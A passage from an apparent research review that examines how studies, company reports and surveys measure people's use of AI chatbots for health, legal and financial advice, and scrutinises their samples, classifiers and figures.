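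OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication called OpenAI Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It shows only the broad topics, so readers can't follow health questions month by month, which is where a fixed list should be most useful. If practical guidance grows, the cause could be questions about symptoms or about school essays. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced country-by-country data in August, gives no health figure either. OpenAI also has a finer classifier with 53 categories, but *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses it only to count how many different things each user has tried.

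Signals could support a health series, within limits. According to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*, it uses a global sample of 100,000 messages a month and adds random noise for differential privacy. If 5% of those messages were about health, there would be about 5,000, enough to follow the worldwide share. A country that sends 1% of the world's messages would contribute about 50 of them, too few to tell a real change from chance. Signals also excludes users who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations, and people with something sensitive to ask are probably over-represented in that group.

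Even a good series of shares would need careful interpretation, because the health share falls when people make more pictures, even if they ask as many health questions as before. For example, multimedia messages reached 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

### OpenAI's health report

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, published in January 2026. Its three headline figures are global, although its subtitle is about Americans.

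| Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | Share of ChatGPT messages | World |
| One in four | Share of weekly users | World |
| More than 40 million | Users per day | World |
| Seven in ten | Health conversations outside 8am–5pm, local time | US |
| 1.6–1.9 million | Messages per week about health insurance | US |
| About 580,000 | Health messages per week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital | US |

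The change of base has already caused mistakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reported the worldwide number of daily users as a number of Americans, while Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported it correctly. Conversely, OpenAI's summary gives the seven-in-ten figure without saying that it covers only the United States, which is stated only in a later passage. Chengpeng Mou, OpenAI's head of business finance, confirmed the American base in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), but referred to seven in ten messages, whereas the report counts conversations.

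The global user counts are reasonably consistent. One in four of 800 million weekly users is 200 million people. If 40 million ask on any given day, that makes 280 million user-days a week, so the average person who asks about health does so on 1.4 days a week. OpenAI's statement that healthcare averages "billions of messages each week" is harder to explain. In July 2025 people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and 5% of that is 0.9 billion. For 5% to equal two billion, total traffic would have had to more than double in about six months. That may have happened, or the health share may be well above 5%, or OpenAI may have used the phrase loosely.

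The seven-in-ten figure doesn't by itself show that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed. Clinics that open from 8am to 5pm on weekdays are open for 45 of the week's 168 hours, so 73% of messages would fall outside those hours if they were spread evenly over the week. If clinics also opened at weekends, the figure would be 62.5%. An even spread isn't a fair baseline either, because people sleep for much of the night. Comparing the figure with the share of all ChatGPT messages sent outside clinic hours would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't give that share.

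The regional figures have more obvious problems. OpenAI reports an average of more than 580,000 messages a week from "hospital deserts", places far from a hospital, over four weeks in late 2025. But its state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, roughly one week's worth at that rate. The report also describes Wyoming's 4.15% as a share of all messages from hospital deserts, but Wyoming's 3,308 messages are only 0.6% of that total. The 4.15% is more likely the share of Wyoming's own health messages that came from hospital deserts. These discrepancies don't affect the global figures, but they suggest that nobody checked very closely which periods and totals the regional figures were based on.

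OpenAI discloses little about how it got these results. The report attributes its usage figures to "anonymized ChatGPT message data" and defines clinic hours and hospital deserts, but it gives no sample size, classifier prompt, accuracy test or definition of healthcare. Its "more than 5%" doesn't necessarily confirm the 5.7% in the 2025 study, because the two figures may count different messages. The 2025 category included beauty and fitness, which the health report may leave out. The health report may also count insurance appeals, which the 2025 study would have classified as writing.

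### Microsoft's two studies of Copilot

Microsoft's 2025 report on Copilot used a much larger sample of 37.5 million conversations, about 144,000 a day from January to September, and excluded business and school accounts. A classifier gave each conversation one of 30 topics and, separately, one of 11 intents, such as searching, advice or editing. Microsoft adapted the topics from systems for classifying web searches. "Health and Fitness" ranked third overall, behind "Technology" and "Work and Career". On phones it ranked first at every hour of the day and in every month.

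The Copilot report gives only ranks. Health ranks first on phones, which could mean 8% of conversations or 30%, and it would still rank first if its share doubled during the year. The ranking is good evidence that health is a common reason to open Copilot on a phone, but it doesn't show how much health advice Copilot gives.

The health study that followed in March 2026 does report percentages. Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 that the general classifier had labelled Health and Fitness. About 22% came from the United States and 45% were in English. Software removed names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, and a model then paraphrased each conversation in a short English summary. A second classifier assigned each conversation one of 12 health intents drawn up by Microsoft's clinician scientists. It also recorded who the question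 was about and any symptoms or conditions the user had mentioned.

The researchers used TnT-LLM to see what each category contained. In this method, a language model reads batches of summaries and proposes named groups. The model judges which conversations belong together, whereas Anthropic's tool groups them using a map of coordinates. The researchers therefore counted with a fixed list and explored with clusters, the combination that Anthropic recommends to its outside partners.

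General information was the largest category, with over 40% of the health conversations. Nearly one in five concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of a particular person. The one in seven of those that were about somebody else come to roughly 3% of all health conversations. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, in *Health Check*, Microsoft's own summary of the study, add figures for some of the smaller categories:

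- 10.9% concerned symptoms and test results.
- 9% concerned fitness and lifestyle coaching.
- 5.8% concerned finding care, insurance or benefits.

People asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktop computers, where research and academic work was three times as common.

These categories describe purposes, so a subject that matters for safety, such as medicines, can be spread across several of them. Questions about how treatments work make up 18.8% of general information, those about medicines and treatments make up 18.5% of conversations on existing conditions, and those about side effects and interactions make up 6.8% of conversations on symptoms. Weighted by the size of each category, these come to roughly a tenth of health conversations. The estimate is rough because the first group also includes medical procedures and the study publishes only the top five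 clusters in each category. Even so, it is much larger than the share in the one cluster with "medication safety" in its name.

Copilot's general classifier has a separate topic, "Personal Growth and Wellness", whose definition begins with mental health. The health study leaves out conversations given that label. Emotional wellbeing accounts for 3.4% of health conversations during the day, but that figure covers only conversations the general classifier labeled Health and Fitness. The share of distress among Copilot's users could be considerably higher.

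The share of health conversations about emotions rises to 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, and the share about symptoms rises too. Costa-Gomes and colleagues link this to care being hardest to reach at those hours. That may be right, but the shares also rise because academic questions and medical paperwork drop off at night. If 100 daytime conversations include 3.4 about emotions, and at night the total drops to 65 while those 3.4 remain, their share becomes 5.2% even though no more people are asking. Phones also account for more of the conversations at night, and people ask more personal questions on phones at any hour. In January, New Year's resolutions probably distort the figures too, by raising the number of questions about diet and exercise.

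The reliability of these shares depends on the second classifier. Clinical scientists independently labelled a sample of conversations, and the study reports "agreement between the LLM classifier and human annotators". It doesn't give the level of agreement, overall or by category, so that wording could describe 70% or 95%. For a category as small as emotional wellbeing, the difference could be larger than the whole rise from day to night. The study also doesn't say how many conversations were labelled. No researcher saw the raw text of any Copilot conversation in the study, and it doesn't explain where the labelled conversations came from.

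*Health Check* also reports that Microsoft handles more than 50 million health questions a day. This total isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 40 million, because it includes Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as well as Copilot, and counts questions rather than people.

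## How often do people ask what they should do, and how much is at stake?

To find the requests for advice among all conversations on a topic, researchers need a model to classify what each person wanted. The model can then rate how much harm a wrong answer could do. Anthropic has tried this on conversations with Claude, and a team at Stanford University has also rated the stakes of Claude conversations, using a different definition. Their results roughly agree about law and money but conflict about health.

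### Requests for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out requests for personal guidance, in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, typically with questions that begin "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". It found 37,657 such conversations, about 6% of the filtered sample.

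Anthropic introduces the 6% figure alongside the million conversations, but 37,657 is less than 4% of a million, so the 6% appears to be a share of the sample left after filtering by user. That filtering gives someone with 50 coding sessions the same weight as someone who asked once about a rash. If heavy users mostly bring work tasks, guidance makes up less than 6% of all conversations. The share of people who asked for guidance at some point in those two months is almost certainly higher than 6%, because the filtered sample leaves out most of what frequent users asked.

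The definition excludes requests for objective information and for opinions in general terms. "Should I stop my statin?" counts, but "How long does a tenant have to answer an eviction notice?" doesn't, even if the person asking could lose their home. The definition also includes low-stakes questions, such as how to talk to a crush. The 6% therefore measures how often people ask what they should do, which only partly overlaps with how often they seek high-stakes advice.

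*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) defines advice more broadly. It instructs its classifier to judge a message by its meaning instead of its phrasing, so someone who describes an eviction and plainly wants help deciding what to do would count without writing "should I". The classifier also counts requests to recommend a film or a brand of headphones. But it reads only the user's first message, so it would miss a person who first asks what a drug does and later asks whether to stop taking it.

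Four subjects made up 76% of the guidance conversations in the Anthropic study: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). In the whole filtered sample, people therefore asked for guidance on health in about 1.6% of conversations and on money in about 0.6%. The health figure is far below the 5.7% of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI's researchers put under health, fitness and beauty. One would expect this gap if people who ask about health mostly want information rather than guidance, although the two services also have different users, and one study counts conversations while the other counts messages.

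Each conversation counted only under its most prominent subject. If a woman asked whether to leave a husband who controls their savings, her conversation would probably count under relationships, and the totals would leave out the financial and legal parts of her decision.

Anthropic had used a similar method a year earlier to study emotional support. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. The researchers first removed writing tasks, such as drafting an advertisement for a coaching business, then kept conversations that people had started out of an emotional or psychological need, including relationship advice, coaching, counselling and companionship. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

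Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports a check of Claude's labels on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Human raters agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. The raters found the types hard to separate because people combined several kinds of request. For example, a conversation about a bad week at work could include advice on a colleague, coaching on a promotion and signs of burnout.

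The 2025 study deliberately excluded requests for medical information, even when they were emotionally significant. A woman who asks what a lump in her breast could be is therefore not counted in the 2.9%, and she wouldn't be counted in the 6% either unless she also asked what she should do. Because the two figures use such different definitions, comparing them doesn't show whether requests for help grew between 2025 and 2026.

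### How Anthropic rated the stakes

Anthropic also had a model rate how much was at stake in the guidance conversations. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news article about the study, gives the share rated high or extremely high-stakes in four subjects:

- 94% of legal conversations
- 82% of parenting conversations
- 81% of health conversations
- 80% of financial conversations.

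Anthropic gives immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt as examples of topics where wrong guidance "may lead to serious and irreversible consequences".

High-stakes health conversations make up about 22% of all guidance conversations, and high-stakes financial ones about 9%, according to a rough estimate that combines these ratings with the subject shares. Together they total roughly 11,500 conversations, or 1.8% of the filtered sample. Including legal and parenting questions would raise the figure, as would including the factual questions that the definition excludes.

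According to ThePrint, Claude acknowledged its limits in 47% of guidance conversations and in 72% of those with very high stakes. The model that classified the conversations detected no such acknowledgement in the other 28% of very high-stakes conversations, which is less reassuring than Anthropic's general statement that in high-stakes settings Claude "appropriately acknowledges its limits and recommends human guidance".

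Neither percentage measures whether the guidance was good. Claude could say that it isn't a doctor and then give the wrong dose, or it could give excellent advice, such as telling Maria Kowalski to phone her father's doctor at once, without mentioning its own limits. The rise from 47% to 72% may also be partly due to how the stakes were rated. If the model that rated them read Claude's replies as well as the questions, a warning to see a doctor could have led it to rate the stakes higher. The two ratings would then rise together even if Claude were no more careful when the stakes were high.

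Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic doesn't say how many. Telling them to consult a lawyer helps them little, so the quality of the rest of the answer matters more. Anthropic plans to build tests for high-stakes subjects with these users in mind.

22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This is a minimum, because few people list everyone they have spoken to when they ask a chatbot a question, so the other 78% did not necessarily rely on Claude alone. Seeking support elsewhere does not necessarily protect people, since a friend, for example, may know no more about warfarin than they do.

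People's responses to the advice may also indicate how much they rely on it. Parenting conversations averaged fewer than seven turns, and parents questioned or rejected what Claude told them in only 7.9% of them. Conversations about relationships averaged 22 turns, and people questioned or rejected the advice in 21%. ThePrint infers that parents appear to accept the answer and move on. That may be true, but a parent who stops typing after three messages may instead have phoned a nurse, and the transcript would look the same.

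### The Stanford study of consequential work

Shao and colleagues at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab studied how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude, whether or not they wanted advice, using 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A model assigned each conversation to one of four tiers based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many people would see it, and how serious the consequences of an error would be. It labeled a conversation "not applicable" if it contained no task with clear stakes.

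| Tier | What it covers | Example given to the model | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Reversible, private, minimal impact | Drafting personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | Partly reversible or internal to a team | Updating internal documentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo, or has a high internal cost | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
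| High-stakes | Irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |

The most quoted result is that 56% of conversations with a task the model could assess were consequential or high-stakes. There was no such task in 34% of all conversations, so the consequential or high-stakes share of all conversations is about 37%. Anthropic left out this qualification in its August announcement of the outside studies, writing that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks.

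To compare subjects, Shao and colleagues gave each tier a value, from 0 for ephemeral to 3 for high-stakes, and averaged the values across each subject's conversations to get its Task Criticality Index. Legal and financial guidance scored highest at 2.14, followed by business (1.75) and career support (1.70). Software development scored 1.37 and creative content 1.25. Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored 1.19, higher than only academic coursework (1.06).

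About 24% of the legal and financial conversations were high-stakes, which seems far below the 94% and 80% in Anthropic's guidance study. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as high-stakes. High-stakes conversations score 3, so they contribute 0.72 to the average score of 2.14. For the rest to contribute the other 1.42, between 66% and 71% of all the conversations must have been consequential, the next tier down. The top two tiers together therefore held 90% to 95% of the conversations, close to what Anthropic found when it combined its own top two levels.

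The same arithmetic doesn't reconcile the results for health. With an average of 1.19, at most about 60% of health conversations could have reached the top two tiers, even if all the rest were ephemeral, but Anthropic's figure was 81%. One reason is that the Stanford category includes all health and lifestyle conversations, while the guidance study kept only those in which someone asked what to do.

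The definition of stakes is probably another reason. Shao and colleagues set out to study work, and their instructions to the model reflect that. The examples of high-stakes tasks are a regulatory filing, a software release affecting thousands of users, a contract and a security patch. The description of the top tier includes major public, financial or legal impact, but not injury or illness. Their summary of the method lists safety as a kind of high impact, but the instructions do not. A private question also scores low on visibility, however dangerous the answer. A model could still classify a wrong dose as irreversible and put it in the top tier, but none of the examples would lead it to do so.

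The index therefore gives good reason to think people bring serious legal and financial matters to Claude, but it is poor evidence that health questions matter less than creative writing.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the tiers with WildChat conversations, two of which show how much the labels depend on the kind of document requested. In one, a student wants a 1,000-word speech about the Rohingya crisis for a school politics course. This counts as consequential because the speech has an audience, deals with a sensitive subject and could affect a grade. The 56% therefore includes some homework. In the other, a user asks in one sentence for an application to stop a trademark registration, and the chatbot returns a template with blanks for the names. This counts as high-stakes because it could become a legal filing, but the conversation doesn't show whether the user owns a threatened business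 or is perhaps practising for a law exam.

As the stakes rose, conversations grew from an average of 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people appeared to use the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But people were also less likely to rework the output on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones (52% versus 60%), and more likely to ask only for explanations (21% versus 11%). In their results, Shao and colleagues take that last difference as a sign that people examine the answer closely before relying on it, though in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Both are possible, since someone who asks for an explanation may be checking the answer or may lack the knowledge to challenge it.

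### Judging stakes without knowing the person

The stakes also depend on the person, and in both studies the model knew only what was in the conversation. Consider two invented questions:

- "Should I take the new job?" sounds like an ordinary career question. If the person's visa depends on their present employer, resigning could cost them the right to stay in the country.
- "Should I contest this parking ticket?" is a legal question, but for most people the worst outcome is a modest fine.

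A model that judges stakes by subject will rate some questions too low and others too high. Anthropic's model rated 94% of legal conversations as high-stakes, which suggests that it may rely heavily on subject. When nearly every legal question gets a high rating, the rating adds little to the label "legal". But 94% could be right if people ask Claude what to do about the law mainly when they are in real trouble. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

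People sometimes supply the missing facts later. ThePrint reports that in 38% of guidance conversations, users added new details partway through to redirect Claude. A model that rates the whole conversation can take account of details that a model reading only the opening message would miss. But its rating still depends on people knowing which facts matter. Someone who doesn't know that a cold remedy contains paracetamol has no reason to mention having taken it.

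Ordinary accuracy checks won't reveal this kind of error. Anthropic's researchers compared a small number of the model's judgments with their own, using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Shao and colleagues compared labels on WildChat. In both cases the human readers had the same text as the model and lacked the same facts about the person, so they could agree with the model every time and still be wrong about the job offer.

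How much the errors matter also depends on how the ratings are used. If as many questions are rated too serious as too harmless, the overall percentage may be about right. But a company that used the ratings to choose which conversations to check for unsafe advice would still miss the visa holder and anyone else whose danger came from something they hadn't typed. Researchers could estimate how often missing facts change a rating by recruiting volunteers to share both their conversations and their circumstances. The model would rate each conversation from the text alone, then again with the facts about the person added, and the researchers would count how many ratings changed.

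## What do volunteers' conversations and surveys show about health?

Researchers outside the AI companies can study how people use AI assistants for health without a company's permission by asking volunteers for copies of their conversations or by running surveys. The results of both methods depend on who agrees to take part.

### A year of conversations from 65,689 adults

The School of Communication and Information at Rutgers University runs State of the Prompt, whose panel members shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. On the project's front page, the researchers describe the panel as opt-in but don't mention how they recruited members, whether they paid them or whether they weighted the results. Weighting means counting some people's data more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Without weighting, the percentages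 describe only the panel, which may be younger, older or better educated than ChatGPT's American users.

A language model used only the person's messages to label each conversation with one of 28 main subjects. A question about running shoes therefore couldn't be labeled as health just because ChatGPT's reply suggested seeing a doctor. But because the labels ignore the replies, they can't show whether ChatGPT answered well.

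Rutgers publishes only totals. Visitors to its website can compare groups on a dashboard, or type a question and get an answer that software writes from those totals. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they can't check the labels.

Health was the most common main subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. Volunteers asked a question in four in five of these conversations and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

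About half of the panel had all the health conversations that the model recognised. The adults averaged about 52 conversations each over the year, or one a week, and 49% had at least one about health. Roughly 347,000 conversations were mainly about health, so those people must have averaged at least 11 health conversations each.

For another report, the Rutgers researchers used a classifier to check every conversation specifically for health, including emotional support, and the share rose from 10.2% to 22%. Emotional support made up 20% of these health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, the share would still be 17.6%. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from conversations that are mainly about something else, such as planning a holiday around dialysis appointments. The 22% figure is more useful for assessing safety, because a wrong answer about dialysis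 is just as dangerous when the conversation is mainly about a holiday.

The breakdown of the 22% is harder to follow. Rutgers says emotional support is the largest kind of health conversation, at 20%, but also that "the classic symptom or condition question" makes up a quarter. Both can be true only if that quarter combines several smaller kinds.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the ChatGPT conversations in its collection, or 38,165, contained explicit personal health information. This percentage is very similar to the earlier figure for health conversations, but largely by coincidence, because someone who asks "What does high cholesterol mean?" has a health conversation without disclosing anything about their own health. The most common kind of disclosure was background such as age, gender or occupation, which people gave to put a health or fitness question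 in context. Only 16% of the disclosures, or about 3.4% of all conversations, involved pain, rashes, vital signs and similar complaints. In 632 conversations, people included a direct clinical identifier such as a medical record number.

Estimates of mental health use depend even more on the definition. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study that used one classifier to score the same WildChat conversations under two definitions. The share that qualified was 0.21% when the definition required a real, identifiable person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when any mental health content counted. The Rutgers estimate that 4.4% of conversations offered emotional support could also be much lower under a stricter definition.

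### Who agrees to share their chats

Other researchers have collected complete ChatGPT histories from smaller groups. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get their data from OpenAI, and then donated it. The researchers explained the risks before asking for consent, and paid $5 for the conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the donors averaged more than 400 conversations each. The study therefore can't show what occasional users ask, such as someone who uses ChatGPT once a year to ask about a lump.

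*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* uses the same panel as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of four countries. The researchers recruited the panel through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Participants exported their whole conversation history, and a script on their own device removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The researchers call the panel a convenience sample because they took people willing to share for money and set no quotas for age, gender, education, or whether people lived in cities or the countryside.

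Removing names may reassure some people, but others will still refuse to share their conversations. KFF (2026) reports that 77% of US adults are concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Even so, 41% of those who had turned to AI for health in the past year had uploaded information such as test results or a doctor's notes. People who accept that risk to get a quick answer may not want to share the same conversation with a university.

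An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of all users are seriously ill and ask about health in 25% of their conversations, while everyone else does so in 6%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the true health share is 9.8%. The share in a panel depends on who joins:

- If ill people are half as likely as others to join, they make up a ninth of the panel and the health share falls to 8.1%.
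- If they are twice as likely to join, perhaps because they want to help medical research, they make up a third of it and the share rises to 12.3%.

Nobody could tell from the panel alone which of these had happened. A bigger panel wouldn't help, since the same kinds of people would still refuse. Weighting by age and education wouldn't help either, because ill and healthy people can have the same age and education.

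Volunteers can also keep conversations out of the record. They can delete a conversation about a sexually transmitted infection before exporting the rest, and they may take an embarrassing question to another assistant if they know researchers will study next month's chats.

Comparisons within a panel are usually more reliable than its totals. Rutgers found that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. If worried parents of both sexes were equally reluctant to join, both rates would be too low but the ratio would hardly change. Volunteering would distort the ratio only if it differed between mothers and fathers, for example if the panel attracted mothers but not fathers of sick children.

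### What two national polls found

Good polls reduce the volunteering problem by inviting people at random. KFF surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, most of them from a panel that the research company SSRS recruits through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers. It also called or texted randomly generated prepaid mobile numbers, partly to reach more Black and Hispanic people. Yam's August report uses a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation with its own randomly selected panel.

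Pew asked whether people ever use AI chatbots for each of eight health reasons, and counted anyone who chose at least one. KFF asked whether people had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year, then asked about particular purposes. The results are close despite the different questions.

| Purpose | Pew: share of adults who ever do this | KFF: share of adults who did this in the past year |
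|---|---|---|
| Any health use | 34% | 32% |
| Symptoms | 25% | 27%, including general information about conditions |
| Treatments | 22% | 19% |
| Lab results | 20% | 19%, including other tests and diagnoses |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 15% | 16% |

(The KFF figures for particular purposes cover physical health only.)

The last row comes closest to high-stakes advice, because someone who wrongly decides to stay at home may get treatment too late. About one adult in six or seven has used a chatbot to help decide whether to stay at home. The polls agree, which is good evidence that these figures are roughly right, but SSRS conducted Pew's survey and supplied most of KFF's respondents, so Pew's and KFF's results could share some errors.

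Both organisations give a margin of error, which covers chance differences in who is selected. KFF's is 3 percentage points for the whole sample, so its 32% is compatible with a true figure between 29% and 35%. EMARKETER's *Consumers Want Healthcare Providers to Disclose AI Use* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the Pew survey. The two-point difference between the polls could easily be chance, so they don't show that use grew between March and June.

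The margin of error doesn't account for people who refuse to take part. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the members invited to an earlier survey of the same panel, in February 2026, responded. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who declined to join the panel or had since left it. If people who like answering questions on a screen also like asking chatbots questions, the estimate of chatbot use will be too high. KFF tries to correct for this by weighting its sample on how often people use the internet, as well as on age, education and other traits.

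*LLMs for health* (2026) used a Dutch survey to study people's willingness to discuss sensitive health topics with a chatbot. The research institute Centerdata invited 1,720 people and got usable answers from 1,388 adults, or 80.7%. That rate leaves out anyone who had refused to join the panel, so it is comparable to Pew's 87%, not its 3%. The participants were 51 on average, and nearly half were highly educated. Their use of chatbots for health information averaged 1.53, with a standard deviation of 1.22. If the scale ran from 1 for "never" to 7, at least two thirds of them must have answered "never", which would be consistent with the American polls.

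### How much the wording matters

In June 2025, the polling company Verasight tested two wordings of a question about using AI for health information, giving each to a random half of its sample. In *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*, 51% of 510 adults said they had never used "a large language model" for this in the past year. In *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*, 48% of the other 490 said they had never used "an artificial intelligence tool". Both questions named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. Each half had a margin of error of more than five points, so the three-point gap is not evidence that the technical term confused people.

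There is a larger gap between Verasight, which found about half of adults using AI for health in mid-2025, and KFF and Pew, which found only a third in 2026. Use is unlikely to have fallen that much. Verasight asked how often people had used AI this way and offered "once or twice" as an answer, which a fifth of respondents in each half of the sample chose. That option may have reminded people of a single question they would otherwise have forgotten or thought too minor to mention. Verasight also recruits part of its panel through online targeting, which may bring in more enthusiastic users of technology. The published results don't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

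Far fewer people name AI as their first source of health information. In a YouGov survey, 5% to 11% did, depending on their generation. Millennials were the most likely to name it, at 11%, compared with 8% of the younger Generation Z. In Pew's survey, by contrast, adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots for health at all. Young adults may try chatbots for health more often than older adults but not turn to them first.

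Survey questions about cost have the same problem. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults reported using chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, but they may include many people who can afford a doctor and like getting a free answer. KFF asked directly about the cost of seeing a provider, and 19% of people who had used AI for health, or about 6% of all adults, said it was a major reason.

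People who can't pay for care still matter for safety, because a professional is less likely to catch a mistake. In a KFF survey, 32% of AI health users with household incomes below $40,000 said cost was a major reason for using AI. But Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. A survey of typical users will therefore mostly describe people with other options, and pollsters need large samples to learn much about people without them.

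### Young adults and mental health

KFF found that 16% of US adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have done so (30% versus 14%). Young adults are more likely to lack insurance, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from age and how much from access to care.

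The 16% includes both requests for information and requests for advice. About 11% of all adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% had sought advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with the AI as they might with a companion.

In the same survey, 16% of young adults had used AI for mental health without then seeing a doctor or mental health professional, more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over. The share is higher among young adults because more of them use AI for mental health, not because those who do are less likely to see a professional afterwards. Among people who had used AI for mental health, 57% of young adults had not followed up with a professional, compared with 58% of users of all ages. For physical health, young users were less likely to follow up with a doctor, with about 58% not doing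 so, compared with 42% of all users.

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, but many of them think it does harm. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), about half of adults under 30 said that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. People who hold this view may be reluctant to admit to using chatbots this way, so polls could understate how many young adults do.

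### What people did next, and what they remember

Among people who had used AI for physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. The margins of error are six and eight points, respectively, so the difference is probably real.

Both figures are hard to interpret. Someone who learns that a bruise is normal after a blood test has no reason to see a doctor, and someone who stays home with chest pain may be in danger, but both count as not following up. Someone who already had an appointment next week counts as following up, whatever the chatbot said. To learn whether the advice changed what someone did, pollsters would have to ask what that person had planned to do before getting it.

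Interviews can reveal some of what transcripts miss. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Texas who consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor when she has a question about a symptom from her weight-loss injections. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she said. Her transcripts would show the symptoms and the answers, but unless she mentioned it, they wouldn't show that each chat had replaced a phone call. One case can't show how common this is, but a pollster could ask thousands of people whether they had used a chatbot instead of calling a doctor.

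Whether people check an AI assistant's answers is difficult to measure with either conversations or surveys. In a Rutgers working paper on political conversations with ChatGPT, users asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Those figures don't include people who opened a news site in another tab or phoned a friend.

Researchers can ask about those steps directly in a survey. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did so with 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. But people know they ought to check, and may claim to do so more often than they do. Surveys therefore probably overstate how often people check, while transcripts probably understate it. In Yun and Bickmore's small survey, people reported cross-checking information from chatbots less often than information from search engines or health websites, but they also reported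 following it less often. Some may not have bothered to check advice they never meant to follow.

Embarrassment probably lowers the figures for health use. In Pew's survey, 18% of adults, more than half of those who use chatbots for health information, reported using them for health information that they were uncomfortable talking about. Some people who hide a problem from their doctor will also hide it from a pollster. Most of Pew's respondents answered online, without an interviewer, but 126 answered by telephone.

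Memory errors can make survey figures too high or too low. Someone may forget asking a single question about a rash ten months ago, or count a question from fourteen months ago as part of the past year. Frequent users are unlikely to forget that they use a chatbot for health, so these mistakes mostly affect people who have asked once or twice. Researchers could measure the errors by asking panel members what they remember and comparing their answers with the conversations they shared.

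People also can't report AI use they didn't notice. Someone who types "metformin side effects" into a search engine may read an AI-written summary and truthfully answer that they have never asked a chatbot about their health. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, more than twice the share who had turned to an AI tool. It warns that much of the public may be getting AI-generated health information through search engines. The polls' figure of about a third may be a fair estimate of how many Americans choose to ask AI about their health, but the number who read AI-generated health information is probably much higher.

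## What is known about legal and financial questions?

Much less evidence exists on legal and financial questions than on health. No AI company has published a study of legal or financial conversations like Microsoft's analysis of 500,000 health conversations on Copilot, and the companies' general reports divide these questions among several broad categories. The best figures come from British surveys. About one in six people with a legal dispute had discussed it with a chatbot, and 16% of people who manage their own finances used AI to help.

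### Where the questions go in company data

ChatGPT's and Copilot's topic lists have no category for law, and Google's system divides both legal and financial questions among several categories. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted 14.7 million interactions from two weeks of April 2026, most of them with the Gemini app or with AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. They classified personal use with categories from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spent a day. Dealing with a lawyer or a bank falls under "Professional & Personal Care Services", along with seeing a doctor, a hairdresser or a vet. The whole category made up 4.8% of conversations. Household budgets and bills fall under household management, and taxes and fines under government services. A question from someone who can't afford to pay a fine could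 fall under any of the three.

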